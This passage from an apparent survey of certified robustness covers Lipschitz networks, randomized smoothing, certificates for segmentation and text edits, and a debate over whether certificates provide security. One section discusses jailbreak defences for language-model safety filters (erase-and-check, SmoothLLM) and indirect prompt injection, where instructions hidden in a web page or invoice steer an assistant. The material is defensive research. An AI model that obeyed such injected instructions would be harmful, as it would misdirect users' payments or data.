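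Bounding the intersection and the union separately gives too low a bound on their ratio, intersection over union (IoU). The smallest possible intersection is 64 and the largest possible union is 144, which gives a bound of only 0.44, but no single box can produce both because the first requires a small box and the second a large one. In 2024 Noémie Cohen, Mélanie Ducoffe and colleagues published IBP IoU, a verification method for this measure. Super-DeepG does not yet handle boxes, and its developers name runway detection as their next step.

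Smoothing can certify box coordinates if the program takes the median of the predictions over noisy copies, as Chiang and colleagues proposed in 2020. Extreme values affect a median much less than an average. By the formula used earlier for votes, a change of length ‖δ‖ can shift the median no further than the values previously at percentiles Φ(−‖δ‖/σ) and Φ(‖δ‖/σ). For σ = 0.25 and a change of 36/255, these are the 29th and 71st percentiles. If the 42% of predictions between them place a box edge in nearly the same position, the median can barely move.

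### A class for every pixel

Semantic segmentation assigns a class, such as road or pedestrian, to each pixel. Proving that none of a million pixels changes class is usually infeasible, so researchers bound how many can change.

Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, do this with a Lipschitz network. Every pixel has its own margin M and therefore its own radius M/(L√2), as in ordinary classification. But an attacker has to share one budget ε among all the pixels. Changes to the scores of different pixels are perpendicular, so the squares of their lengths add up, and the attacker can change a set of pixels only if

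R₁² + R₂² + … + Rₙ² ≤ ε²

The program sorts the pixels by radius and adds up the squared radii until the next one would exceed the squared budget. For example, with a budget of 0.1 and five correctly classified pixels with radii 0.03, 0.04, 0.06, 0.08 and 0.12, the first four are each vulnerable when considered separately. The squared radii of the first three add up to 0.0061, which is within the squared budget of 0.01, but including the fourth would raise the total to 0.0125, so at most three pixels can change at once.

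The results below are for Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes from German and neighbouring cities, at 1024×1024 pixels. SegCertify (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2021) uses randomized smoothing and leaves pixels unclassified when it cannot certify them. Massena and colleagues counted those pixels as errors.

| ℓ2 radius | Method | Certified pixel accuracy | Runs of the network | Time per image |
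|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Lipschitz network | 81.8% | 1 | about 0.1 s |
| 0.1 | SegCertify | 83.1% | 80 | 62 s |
| 0.17 | Lipschitz network | 77.3% | 1 | about 0.1 s |
| 0.17 | SegCertify | 84.8% | 120 | 63 s |

The Lipschitz network is about 600 times faster and nearly as good at the smaller radius, but 7.5 points behind at the larger one. Its speed matters for driving, where a minute per image is too slow to be useful. Both networks are also far larger than exact verifiers can handle. According to Massena and colleagues, the verification competition included only simple segmentation networks with under a million parameters.

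But the radius is tiny for images of this size. A 1024×1024 colour image has 3.1 million values, so a change of length 0.1 spread evenly across them shifts each by about 0.014 of a grey level. The certificate does not cover glare or a dirty lens.

Massena and colleagues also certified a network that marks polyps, growths in the bowel, in endoscopy images. Missing a polyp is the most serious error in this task, so they calculated an upper bound on the share of polyp pixels the network could miss under attack. The bound was 61% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.1 and 87% at 0.3. Real attacks might do less damage, since the calculation assumes that the attacker can change every pixel's scores in the most harmful way at once. Still, a guarantee that the network will find at least 39% of the polyp pixels is too weak to reassure a surgeon. The network takes only about 0.05 seconds per image, which is fast enough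 for use during an examination.

### Certified explanations

ELSA helped to fund certified explanations that build on attribution methods, which score each pixel by its influence on a classification. In *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025) treated attribution as a segmentation problem.

Their program labels the top K% of pixels "important" and the rest "unimportant", and repeats this on 100 noisy copies of the image. If it can establish that a pixel has the same label in more than 75% of all possible noisy copies, it certifies that label. Otherwise it abstains. With σ = 0.15, the certified radius is 0.15·Φ⁻¹(0.75), or about 0.10 in ℓ2. A statistical correction keeps the chance of any false certificate in the image below 0.1%, even though the program tests about 50,000 pixels.

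Anani and colleagues applied this to 12 attribution methods and five ImageNet classifiers, including ResNet-152 and a vision transformer, on 100 images. The two best methods overall were RISE, which hides random parts of the image and records how the classification changes, and LRP, which traces the classifier's output back through its layers. For most gradient-based methods, almost no pixels could be certified at the level of the input image.

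A stable explanation can still be uninformative. When Anani and colleagues computed two of the gradient methods at the network's last layer instead, the methods had some of the highest shares of certified pixels but produced nearly the same grid pattern for every image. To detect such cases, the researchers arranged four images in a square and checked whether the certified pixels lay in the image that showed the class in question. The two methods did no better than chance. The researchers also deleted the certified pixels and measured how far the classifier's confidence fell. It fell steeply for RISE and LRP at the input level, which suggests that the classifier had relied on those pixels.

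### Distribution shift

All these certificates start from a particular image. For distribution shift, ELSA instead sought a guarantee that limits the average loss on any data source Q within a distance ρ of the original source P. This guarantee depends on how one measures that distance.

One option is to assume a limit on the share of future cases that differ from the tested ones. If a driving system misclassifies 5% of images in dry weather and at most 10% of future images show snow, its overall error rate is at most 15%, even if it misclassifies every image with snow.

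The Wasserstein distance takes into account how much the images change. It is the smallest average distance by which images from P would have to move to become images from Q, provided they keep their labels. If moving an image by a distance t raises its loss by at most K·t, then

average loss on Q ≤ average loss on P + K·ρ

A 1-Lipschitz network gives a suitable K. Let the loss be 1 for a misclassified image and fall linearly to 0 as the margin grows from 0 to 0.2. The margin changes by at most √2 per unit of distance, so K = √2/0.2, or about 7.1. If the average loss on P is 0.25 and ρ is 0.02, the error rate on Q is at most 0.25 + 0.14 = 0.39, or 39%.

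Networks without a known Lipschitz constant need a more general bound, which Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi used in 2018. For any γ ≥ 0, the average loss on Q is at most

γ·ρ + the average over P of [ max over x′ of L(x′) − γ·c(x, x′) ]

Here c measures how far an image moves from x to x′, for example as squared distance, and ρ limits the average of c. The attacker's objective includes a penalty of γ for each unit of c. The inner maximum is as hard to find as in adversarial training, unless the loss is smooth and γ is high. Then there is only one peak, and gradient steps can find it. But a high γ makes the first term large, so the bounds are useful only for small shifts.

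Such guarantees rest on assumptions that are difficult to check. The average loss on P is estimated from a finite test set, which must be a random sample. With 10,000 images and a loss between 0 and 1, a standard bound adds 0.019 to the estimate for 99.9% confidence. It is harder to know whether the new data lie within ρ, because nobody can measure the distance to data that do not exist yet. Pixel distances are also as unsuitable here as they are for single images. Brightening every CIFAR-10 image by 25 grey levels gives a ρ of 5.4, for which the bound in the example exceeds 100%.

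The guarantee also does not protect individual inputs. An average distance of 0.02 allows every image to change by 0.02, or 1% of them to change by 2 while the rest stay the same. The network could be wrong about every image in that 1%, which might include all the images of pedestrians at night.

### Representations without labels

A Lipschitz bound L also guarantees that an attack of size ε moves a representation h(x), which a network has learned without labels, by at most L·ε. Whether L·ε is small enough depends on the task, but the same L applies to many tasks.

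In an image search, for example, the program returns the stored image whose representation is closest to h(x). Let d₁ be the distance to the closest stored image and d₂ the distance to the second closest. An attack can increase d₁ by L·ε and reduce d₂ by the same amount, so the result cannot change if

ε < (d₂ − d₁) / (2L)

For distances of 0.3 and 0.7 and L = 1, the certified radius is 0.2. The certificate uses no labels, so it does not establish that the two images show the same thing. A low L is not enough to make a network useful, because the network also has to keep the representations of different images apart.

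Many of the best networks trained without labels are transformers, but Massena and colleagues excluded attention-based networks because standard attention layers are not Lipschitz. Smoothing avoids this problem. If h(x) always has length at most 1, the average of h over noisy copies of x has a Lipschitz constant of at most √(2/π)/σ, whatever the architecture. For σ = 0.25 this bound is about 3.2, so with the same two distances the radius in the search example would shrink from 0.2 to about 0.06. The program would also have to estimate the average from many runs of the network and subtract a margin for sampling error.

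## Guarantees for language models, 2023 to 2026

A language model continues a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Methods that certify image classifiers are hard to apply to these models.

*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, a 2026 paper on certified defences, points out that the Gaussian noise used in randomized smoothing does not suit text. This is because pixel values can change by tiny amounts, while letters have no values in between. Texts also vary in length, and inserting one character shifts everything after it.

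The outputs make proofs just as difficult. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can write about 10^470 different answers of 100 tokens, and most differences in wording are harmless, so proving that the answer never changes would be pointless. Ruling out harmful answers would be more useful, but there is no agreed formal definition of harm. Researchers usually use another program to classify the answers, and a proof then applies to that program's classifications.

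Size is a further obstacle, since language models can have many billions of parameters and verifiers already struggle with small vision transformers.

### Why attention has no Lipschitz constant

Nearly all language models are transformers, whose attention layers let each token draw on the others. If xᵢ is the list of numbers that represents token i, one attention head computes

- scores: sᵢⱼ = (xᵢW_Q)·(xⱼW_K)/√d
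- weights: aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₗ exp(sᵢₗ)
- outputs: yᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ·xⱼW_V

Training determines the matrices W_Q, W_K and W_V, and d is a fixed size. Because the score multiplies one token by another, a large xⱼ can amplify a small change in xᵢ. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih proved in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) that this amplification has no limit.

An example with three tokens shows why. Suppose the tokens are the numbers 0, s and −s, and d and all the matrices are 1. The first token's scores are all 0, so its output is the plain average, which is 0. If the first token increases slightly, the weights shift towards s and away from −s, and the output rises at a rate of 2s²/3 + 1/3. This rate is 1 for s = 1, 67 for s = 10 and 6,667 for s = 100, and it keeps growing with s, so no finite Lipschitz constant covers every s.

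Limiting the inputs to a fixed range makes the constant finite, but it then depends on the range. Kim and colleagues instead based the score on the negative squared distance between xᵢW_Q and xⱼW_K, with W_Q = W_K. This makes the constant finite for all inputs. However, their ℓ2 bound on the constant grows roughly as √N·log N for N tokens, so it is more than ten times as large for a text 100 times as long.

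Brau and colleagues describe other replacements, including one that rescales the scores during training. LipsFormer, a vision transformer from 2023, uses a scaled cosine similarity and also replaces layer normalization, which can amplify changes enormously when a token's values are nearly equal. As of October 2026, Brau and colleagues knew of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, and they consider these designs better suited to stabilising training than to certification. Hu and colleagues also cite the difficulty of controlling attention, and LipNeXt does not use attention.

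Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, measured how much such a bound reduces a language model's accuracy. Their 145-million-parameter transformer with a bound of 10 predicted the next token of internet text correctly 21.2% of the time, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary model. They had to raise the bound to 10^264 to match the ordinary model.

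The network's true sensitivity is probably far lower than its proven bound of 10^264. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest value inside the network was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary model. But a certificate must be calculated from the proven bound, and dividing any realistic margin by that number leaves a radius of practically zero.

A verifier can avoid global constants by bounding attention only near a given input. *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) studies this problem for a single head. The main difficulty is the product of the query (the token that does the attending) and the key in the attention score, rather than the exponentials. A program can efficiently compute the exact worst case for common kinds of limits on the input changes if the query stays fixed, but the product makes the problem NP-hard, even with two tokens, once the query can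 vary too.

Ataei's approximate method overestimates the worst case by an amount that shrinks with the square of the radius. The output's range of movement shrinks only roughly in proportion to the radius, so the bound is relatively more accurate at smaller radii. On the attention heads of GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, the method's bounds were typically four to twenty times tighter than those from CROWN and α-CROWN. These results cover changes to the numerical inputs of individual heads and do not certify GPT-2's answers.

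### Certificates against edits

Many text certificates cover only attacks that replace words with listed synonyms. Ten words with five synonyms each give 6^10, or about 60 million, versions of a sentence. A verifier can enclose each word's options in a box and propagate intervals or zonotopes through the network, as for images. Researchers have also done this for transformers. The method needs the list because, if any word could replace any other, the boxes would contain every sentence of the same length.

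In *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025) allow any edit to individual characters. The Levenshtein distance between two texts is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one into the other. They calculate a bound G on how much one edit can change a convolutional text classifier's margin. The certified number of edits is the margin divided by G, rounded down.

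Suppose a classifier with G = 1 labels "The film was good" as positive with a margin of 2.3. The certificate covers up to two edits, so "The fil was goood" is guaranteed to get the same label. It does not cover "The film was bad", which is three edits away and should get a different label. It also does not cover "The movie was good", a harmless change that takes five edits.

A single edit can reverse a sentence's meaning. "The drug is now safe" and "The drug is not safe" differ by one letter, so a classifier certified for one edit on either sentence must give both the same label. The number of edits is therefore a poor measure of how much the meaning changes, much as ℓp norms are a poor measure of how different two images look to people.

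The table gives percentages for four tasks, averaged over three training runs. For each task, it shows the variant with the highest certified accuracy at one edit. "Exact" is the share of texts that stay correctly classified under every possible single edit, which the researchers found by testing every edit.

| Task | Clean | Exact, 1 edit | Certified, 1 edit | Certified, 2 edits | Time to try all single edits | Time to certify |
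|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics (AG-News) | 74.8 | 62.1 | 38.8 | 13.9 | 29 s | 0.010 s |
| Sentiment of short sentences (SST-2) | 69.7 | 45.2 | 18.7 | 1.8 | 2.3 s | 0.002 s |
| Fake news | 98.0 | 92.0 | 91.3 | 75.3 | 979 s | 0.014 s |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 74.6 | 67.4 | 31.4 | 5.9 | 130 s | 0.005 s |

The method is thousands of times faster than trying every edit, and it can handle two edits. A news text can have up to 85,686 variants at one edit, which a computer can check, but billions at two. On most tasks, though, the bound is loose. For news topics, it certifies 38.8% of texts at one edit, although 62.1% are robust. The fake-news results are much better but come from only 50 texts.

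Making a network certifiable also lowers its accuracy. After ordinary training, a network of the same kind reached 86.1% accuracy on held-out SST-2 sentences but could not be certified on any of them. The certifiable version reached 65.6%, compared with 55.7% for always giving the same answer.

All these classifiers have a single convolutional layer. Abad Rocamora and colleagues explain that transformers raise two problems besides attention. First, a tokenizer groups characters into tokens, so changing one letter can alter the grouping, and nobody has a Lipschitz bound for that step. Second, transformers that read single characters instead tend to perform poorly. In his 2025 talk to ELSA, Brau listed networks with this kind of edit bound among the field's future challenges.

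### Certified safety filters

A safety filter labels requests to a language model as safe or harmful. It is an ordinary two-class classifier, so researchers can certify it without defining what counts as a harmful answer.

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) gives a guarantee for a safety filter against attackers who append a string of tokens to a harmful request. Its procedure, erase-and-check, runs the filter on the whole request and on the versions left after removing the last token, the last two, and so on up to d tokens. It rejects the request if the filter flags any version.

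If the filter flags a request P and an attacker appends any string of at most d tokens, one of the shortened versions is P itself, so the filter flags that version and the procedure rejects the request. The certified accuracy on harmful requests therefore equals the filter's accuracy on the same requests without an attack.

With the language model Llama 2 as the filter, that figure was 92% on AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests. DistilBERT, a much smaller model trained for the task, reached 100%, but its training examples came from the same collection, so it may do worse on other requests.

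A filter that rejects everything would also reach 100%, so the share of safe requests accepted matters just as much. In tests with d = 20, the procedure accepted 97% of safe requests with Llama 2 and 98% with DistilBERT, but these rates are not guaranteed.

The number of times the procedure must run the filter depends on where the attacker can add tokens. If the attacker can add 20 tokens only at the end, it takes 21 runs. If the 20 tokens can form a block anywhere in a 40-token request, it takes up to about 800 runs, and if they can be scattered, it takes more than 600 billion. The proof also assumes that the altered request contains the original intact, so it does not cover attackers who reword or translate the request.

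Randomized smoothing can also work for text if random deletion replaces noise. The method in the 2026 paper on certified defences deletes parts of the user's query but leaves the operator's instructions intact, since the application depends on them. In a simple version, a filter classifies many copies of a 100-token request, each reduced to ten randomly chosen tokens. Suppose it flags 95% of all possible copies. If an attacker replaces five tokens, 58% of the copies contain none of the five and are unchanged, so the flagged share can fall by at most 42 percentage points, to 53%, and the filter still rejects the request by majority vote. With six replaced tokens, the lower bound drops to 47%, so the certificate no longer guarantees rejection.

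Five tokens are roughly four English words, and even a guarantee of that size requires the filter to detect a harmful request from a tenth of its text.

SmoothLLM, which Robey, Wong and colleagues proposed in 2023, protects the language model's answers directly. According to *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), SmoothLLM changes random characters in several copies of a prompt and combines the model's answers. If most are refusals, it returns a refusal. Its original certificate was based on the assumption that an attack string always fails once at least k of its characters have changed.

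Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested this assumption on two models with 7 billion parameters, Llama 2 and Vicuna, and found that it did not hold. For one attack on Llama 2, the success rate after k random changes was approximately

0.292·exp(−0.376k) + 0.013

The old assumption is too optimistic, although they call it overly conservative, because it treats attacks as harmless when some still succeed. Their replacement assumes that at most a share ε of the altered copies succeed after k or more changes. By the formula, k = 6 is enough for ε = 5%, but no k is enough for ε = 1% because the curve levels off at 1.3%.

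In Kumarappan and Mehrotra's example, SmoothLLM changes 24 characters in each copy of a 240-character prompt containing a 100-character attack string. At least six of the changes fall within the string in 97.8% of cases, so each copy defeats the attack with a probability of at least 0.978 × 0.95, or about 0.93. They suggest ten copies for a 95% guarantee, which means generating ten answers instead of one, but by their formula three copies are enough and give 98.6%.

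This guarantee is much weaker than the one for erase-and-check. The value of ε comes from tests on known attacks, and a string that survives random changes better would have a higher ε. The result therefore applies only to attacks that resemble the tested ones, and a new attack could invalidate it just as it could invalidate an ordinary test. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) analyses this family of defences theoretically and adds a second step intended to keep the answers useful.

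### Bounding the rate of bad answers

Sampling can provide a guarantee for a model of any size if an average is enough. Someone draws n prompts at random from a stated source, runs the model on each and has the answers judged. If none of the answers is bad, then with confidence 1 − α the true rate of bad answers is at most

1 − α^(1/n)

For 10,000 prompts and 99.9% confidence, this is 0.07%. The calculation is the same as for a unanimous vote in randomized smoothing, but the samples are different prompts instead of noisy copies of one input.

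Kumar and colleagues used a similar bound because Llama 2's classifications vary from run to run. They drew 60,000 samples from their harmful requests, which put the filter's measured accuracy within one percentage point of the true value with 99.9% confidence. That true value is an average over their collection, so it may not apply to other requests.

A rate of 0.07% still allows 700 bad answers in a million. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take about 6.9 million prompts without a bad answer. If the judge overlooks a fifth of bad answers, the bound rises from 0.07% to almost 0.09%.

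A more serious limitation is that the bound, like the average guarantees for smoothing, does not guarantee robustness for any particular input, and attackers do not choose their prompts at random.

### ELSA's case study and guarantees by system design

ELSA devoted a case study in its 2023 agenda to language models and the assistants built on them. The case study's main technical concern was that these models cannot reliably distinguish data from instructions, or trusted sources from untrusted ones. An assistant that reads a web page may therefore follow instructions hidden in it, a problem known as indirect prompt injection. Mario Fritz, ELSA's coordinator, had co-written a paper on it that year.

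ELSA wanted developers to apply established lessons from computer security by modelling threats, separating data from instructions and recognising untrusted input. It also called for ways to remove the influence of improperly collected training data and to check models' factual correctness and the origin of their data. It warned that a developer who cannot formally prove that a model never reveals personal data may fall short of EU data protection law. Differential privacy could provide a related guarantee, but ELSA considered it practical only for fine-tuning on smaller sensitive datasets, because nobody had trained a very large model from scratch this way with acceptable accuracy.

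In its agenda, ELSA was pessimistic about defences inside the model. It compared fixing one attack after another to "Whack-A-Mole" and cited theoretical work suggesting that training on human feedback cannot prevent all undesired behaviour. Filtering instructions out of retrieved text may also fail, because a capable filter might follow the hidden instructions itself, while a simpler one might not recognise them when they are encoded. ELSA found it hard to imagine a foolproof solution.

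An alternative is to accept that someone may manipulate the model, and to limit what can happen as a result. In 2025, Brau similarly told ELSA's members that a stand-alone AI model may not be enough to make critical systems safe.

Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise an invoice and send the summary to her accountant. In one possible design, a first model receives only her request and writes a plan to open the invoice, summarise it and send the result to the accountant. A second model reads the invoice and writes the summary but cannot perform any actions. Ordinary software carries out the plan, marks everything derived from the invoice as untrusted and prevents untrusted text from determining a recipient, so the summary can only go to the accountant, whatever the invoice contains.

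The proof is about the software that enforces the rule and does not depend on the second model's weights or size. It covers invoices of any length and any number of edits, even if an attacker completely controls the second model's output. A certificate for the model would show that its output stays the same under a few edits, but would not limit what the rest of the system does with that output.

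But the summary can still be false under this rule. A manipulated invoice could lead the second model to report a false account number, and the accountant might send the payment there. The rule also blocks some legitimate requests, such as replying to an address given in a document, unless the user confirms them. Someone has to foresee which actions could be harmful and mark every source correctly. Restricting the assistant's actions also does not prevent harm from the text itself, such as dangerous advice from a chatbot.

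## The dispute over whether certificates make a system secure

Researchers disagree about how much security a certificate provides once a model is in use. In *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) argue that the research is worthwhile, but admit that its practical impact is unclear, since companies deploy vulnerable models and have not widely adopted certified defences. Cullen and colleagues (2025) are much more sceptical, warning that today's guarantees may be "more security theater than actual security".

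### The 2023 defence

Mangal and colleagues argue mainly that certificates end the cycle of attacks and defences, at least for attackers whose changes stay within the certified radius. They develop this argument separately for a model under test and a model in use.

A developer with a labelled test set can measure a model's certified robust accuracy. Mangal and colleagues prove that the model's accuracy under any attack cannot fall below this figure if changes stay within the radius ε, images of different classes are at least 2ε apart, and the true label never changes within ε of an image. The largest LipNeXt network for CIFAR-10, for example, has a certified robust accuracy of 81.7% at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255. With 10,000 test images, the allowance for sampling error is 1.9 percentage points at 99.9% confidence, so the network's accuracy under attack within that radius should be at least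 79.8% on new images from the same source.

A model in use has no labels to check its predictions against, but it can decline to answer whenever it fails to certify a prediction at radius ε. Suppose an attacker changes an image x by at most ε to produce x′, and the system certifies its prediction for x′. Then x lies within the certified region around x′, so the model gives both images the same class and the attack fails. Mangal and colleagues conclude that an input that passes this check is not an adversarial example.

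This protection makes the system refuse some inputs, and they note that an attacker can exploit failed checks to make it less useful. LipNeXt's results suggest how many images this could affect. A change of length ε reduces a Lipschitz radius by at most ε, so an image is sure to pass after such an attack only if its original radius was at least 2ε. For an ε of 36/255, LipNeXt certifies 68.6% of images at the required 72/255. Another 13.1% are certified at 36/255 but not at 72/255, and for these an attacker may be able to turn a correct answer into a refusal, but not into a wrong answer.

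The check must be fast because it runs on every input. Mangal and colleagues therefore favour Lipschitz networks over exact verification. In a 2021 competition, exact verification needed up to five minutes per question to settle 80% of the questions about a small adversarially trained network.

### Accuracy and robustness

Mangal and colleagues dispute other researchers' claim that robustness inevitably reduces accuracy. They argue that a well-known proof of this claim uses data in which two nearly identical inputs can have different correct labels. If the classes are at least 2ε apart, as they appear to be in standard datasets, a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists.

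Such a classifier can even be easy to certify. With two classes, we can draw the boundary halfway between them and define the score as the distance to that boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other. This score has a Lipschitz constant of 1, and its absolute value is the exact robustness radius. Every image of either class is at least ε from the boundary, so running the classifier once certifies it. Leino proved a general version of this result in 2023.

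Mangal and colleagues acknowledge that although such a function exists, it may not be possible to learn it from a realistic amount of data. In the construction by Prach and Lampert described earlier, for example, the classes are well separated, but 50,000 examples are not enough to learn a robust classifier. There may therefore be a large trade-off in practice even if there is no fundamental one.

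Mangal and colleagues also consider certified training a particularly promising way to obtain robust models. The evidence for this is better for ℓ2 than for ℓ∞. For ℓ2, LipNeXt has 81.7% certified accuracy and 92.7% clean accuracy. At an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, however, the networks in the earlier comparison of certified training methods have at most about 55% clean accuracy, which is an upper limit on their robust accuracy. The best adversarially trained network is 74% accurate under the attacks tried, although it was trained on far more images. A new attack would have to change about a quarter of those correct answers to wrong ones to reduce its accuracy to 55%.

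### Certified answers to attacked inputs

Cullen and colleagues object that an attacker may have altered an input before the system certifies it. Suppose an attacker changes a photograph of a lorry by an ℓ2 distance of 0.5, which moves it 0.2 past the boundary into the class "ship". A verifier can then correctly certify the answer "ship" at a radius of 0.14, so nobody can use the certificate to tell a clean input from an attacked one.

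This result and the theorem of Mangal and colleagues are both correct, because the theorem covers only an attacker who can move an image by at most the certified radius, here 0.14, and this attacker moved it by 0.5. Cullen and colleagues agree that the prediction stays constant if the attacker is known to stay within the radius. An attacked input can therefore pass with a changed class unless something in the deployment limits the attacker to that radius.

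Usually little keeps an attacker's change within the certified radius. The system receives the altered input x′ without the original x, so it cannot measure the distance between them. Researchers originally chose small radii because people would notice larger changes, but in many systems nobody looks at the inputs. Even a careful viewer might miss changes well beyond the usual radii. An ℓ2 change ten times as large as 36/255, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, shifts each value by only 6.5 of 255 levels. Cullen and colleagues likewise observe that current certificates are often too small to rule out imperceptible attacks.

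One reply is that a certificate still forces the attacker to make a larger change, which may take more effort or be easier to detect. The size of this benefit depends on the application. A malware author, for example, may be able to add a hundred harmless features to a file as easily as three. Cullen and colleagues also warn that published certificates may help an attacker, and recommend restricting them to people with trusted access to the model.

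### Certified wrong predictions

A certified prediction can also be wrong without any attack, because a certificate shows that the prediction is stable, not that it is correct. The extreme case is Cullen and colleagues' constant classifier, mentioned earlier, which certifies every input but is useless.

Certified errors follow from the definition of a certificate, so no deployment choice can rule them out. A developer would easily notice a constant classifier, since its certified robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 would be only 10%. But certified errors are harder to notice in a model that works fairly well. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) reports enough figures for three networks to calculate how common certified errors are on ordinary test images. Fashion MNIST contains small greyscale pictures of clothing.

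| Test set | ℓ2 radius | Images certified | Wrong among certified | Wrong among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.74% | 0.4% | about 30% |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 83.65% | 4.9% | 42% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 46.12% | 22% | 60% |

More than a fifth of the certified CIFAR-10 predictions are wrong, so a certified prediction is not necessarily correct. This network is weak, with 57.7% accuracy, and a better one would make fewer certified errors.

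The table also counts against Cullen and colleagues' own conclusion that the absence of a certificate may currently be the only reliable and actionable information a certification method provides. Of the uncertified CIFAR-10 predictions, 40% are correct, and nobody had attacked those images, so a missing certificate is weak evidence of an attack or an error. A certificate raises the chance that a prediction on an ordinary image is correct from 58% to 78%. An operator could, for instance, send uncertified cases to a person first.

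These percentages do not apply to attacked inputs, because an attacker who can exceed the radius may look for inputs that are certified and wrong. Cullen and colleagues suggest that attacked inputs may tend to have smaller radii, since they often lie close to a boundary, but stress that no theory supports relying on this.

### What users expect from a guarantee

Cullen and colleagues' charge of security theatre mainly concerns how people respond to certificates. Someone who hears that a model has a "certified guarantee" may see no need for other security measures, or may not realise that the guarantee covers only one norm and one radius. They point out that an ℓ2 radius of 2 means little to a user who doesn't know whether the region contains many other realistic inputs or none.

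They answer the objection that partial protection is better than none by arguing that a false sense of security could divert attention from stronger measures. This is plausible, but they present no measurements of how people who rely on certificates behave. Their closest comparison is differential privacy, where researchers have begun to study how users understand formal guarantees. If users overestimate certificates, clearer descriptions would address the problem without changing the mathematics. A supplier could state the norm, the radius, the share of certified predictions that were wrong in tests, and the failure rate if the method relies on sampling.

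Cullen and colleagues also want developers to publish more practical information, such as memory use and how far the work can be split between processors. The annual verification competition compares verifiers on equal terms but does not include randomized smoothing or Lipschitz networks, so a company choosing between the three approaches has no common test.

### Small changes and whole systems

In his 2025 talk to ELSA's general assembly, Brau suggested that attacks with a small ℓp norm "may exaggerate the threat" and that models may be more robust in the real world than these attacks indicate. His slides give the median change sufficient to fool an ordinary network, which converts from decibels to about 0.6 of a grey level per value on CIFAR-10 and 0.2 on ImageNet. Making such a precise change requires direct control over the digital image, which someone who can only alter the scene in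 front of a camera does not have.

This does not contradict Cullen and colleagues. An ℓp limit can include changes that a real attacker could not make and exclude easy ones, such as wearing the patterned glasses that researchers have used to fool face recognition. Mangal and colleagues accept both criticisms of ℓp limits but consider resistance to tiny changes a minimum requirement for security-critical uses. They also doubt that anyone can formally define similarity between images in general. If a second network judged similarity, an attacker could try to fool both networks at once.

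Brau also warns that a stand-alone AI model may never be enough to make a critical system safe. This is compatible with the 2023 defence, since Mangal and colleagues treat models as components of larger systems. They cite studies of vehicles and other machines that rely on cameras, in which a more accurate vision model led to stronger formal safety guarantees for the whole system. In one of these studies, models trained for robustness also tended to be more accurate on the inputs where they were robust.

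A certificate can be useful in such a system even though it does not show that the model's answer is correct. Suppose a car brakes when its camera detects a pedestrian and relies on radar whenever the camera's prediction cannot be certified. The certificate supports one step of the safety argument by showing that small changes to the image do not alter the detection. Engineers still have to show that the detector finds pedestrians, that the radar works when the camera does not, and that the car can stop in time. Cullen and colleagues likewise want research on how to combine certificates with other safeguards, such as automatic screening and human operators.

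### Underestimated Lipschitz constants

All these arguments depend on the certifier working correctly. Tobler and colleagues found three exploitable flaws in the published code for GloRo, the Lipschitz method described earlier. GloRo's creators also co-wrote the 2023 defence.

The most dramatic flaw affected the Lipschitz constant L. The certified radius is the margin divided by L√2, so an estimate of L that is half the true value doubles the radius. GloRo's code uses power iteration to estimate the largest factor by which each layer can stretch a vector. This method repeatedly applies the layer's matrix and its transpose to a starting vector. For a layer that doubles its first input and leaves its second unchanged, the true factor is 2. With a starting vector of (1, 1), the first three estimates are 1.58, 1.96 and 1.997. They approach 2 from below, so stopping early always gives too small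 a value. With a starting vector of (0, 1), every estimate is 1.

GloRo's code also contained a bug. After each step, the program divided the vector by its length to keep the numbers manageable, first adding 0.000000001 to the length to avoid dividing by zero. For layers with very small weights, this addition was larger than the length, which made the estimate far too low.

To show the consequences, Tobler and colleagues took an ordinary MNIST network and repeatedly halved the weights of one layer while doubling those of the next, which hardly changes what the network computes. GloRo's code then reported the certified accuracy of 98.42% at radius 1.58 mentioned earlier. They found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the 10,000 images, so the true figure was at most about 13%.

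The other flaws were simpler. The code certified any output in which all classes had exactly the same score, although an input that produces such an output lies on a decision boundary. For a network with extremely small weights, rounding reduced the estimated Lipschitz constant to zero, which made every certified radius infinite.

### A formally verified certifier

Tobler and colleagues responded by writing a new certifier in Dafny, a programming language that checks mathematical proofs about the code. They proved that the certifier certifies an output only if the output is robust, assuming a few standard mathematical facts without proof. The certifier calculates with exact fractions, so its own arithmetic has no rounding errors.

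It also replaces power iteration with Gram iteration, which approaches the true factor from above. Gram iteration repeatedly multiplies a matrix by its own transpose, takes the square root of the sum of the squared entries, and then takes further square roots to undo the multiplications. For the layer in the example, the estimates are 2.24, 2.03 and 2.001. Stopping early makes the certified radius smaller than necessary, but the certificate still holds.

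This safety reduced certified accuracy only slightly. The new program certified 95.74% of the MNIST images, compared with 95.76% for GloRo's code on the same network, and the difference on CIFAR-10 was 0.30 percentage points. Calculating the Lipschitz bounds was slow, taking 17 minutes for the MNIST network and 19 hours for the CIFAR-10 network, but this is needed only once per network, and each output then takes about 8 milliseconds. The program handles only simple fully connected networks without bias terms (constants added to each neuron's input), so it cannot yet certify convolutional networks, which are much more accurate.

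### Rounding in the deployed network

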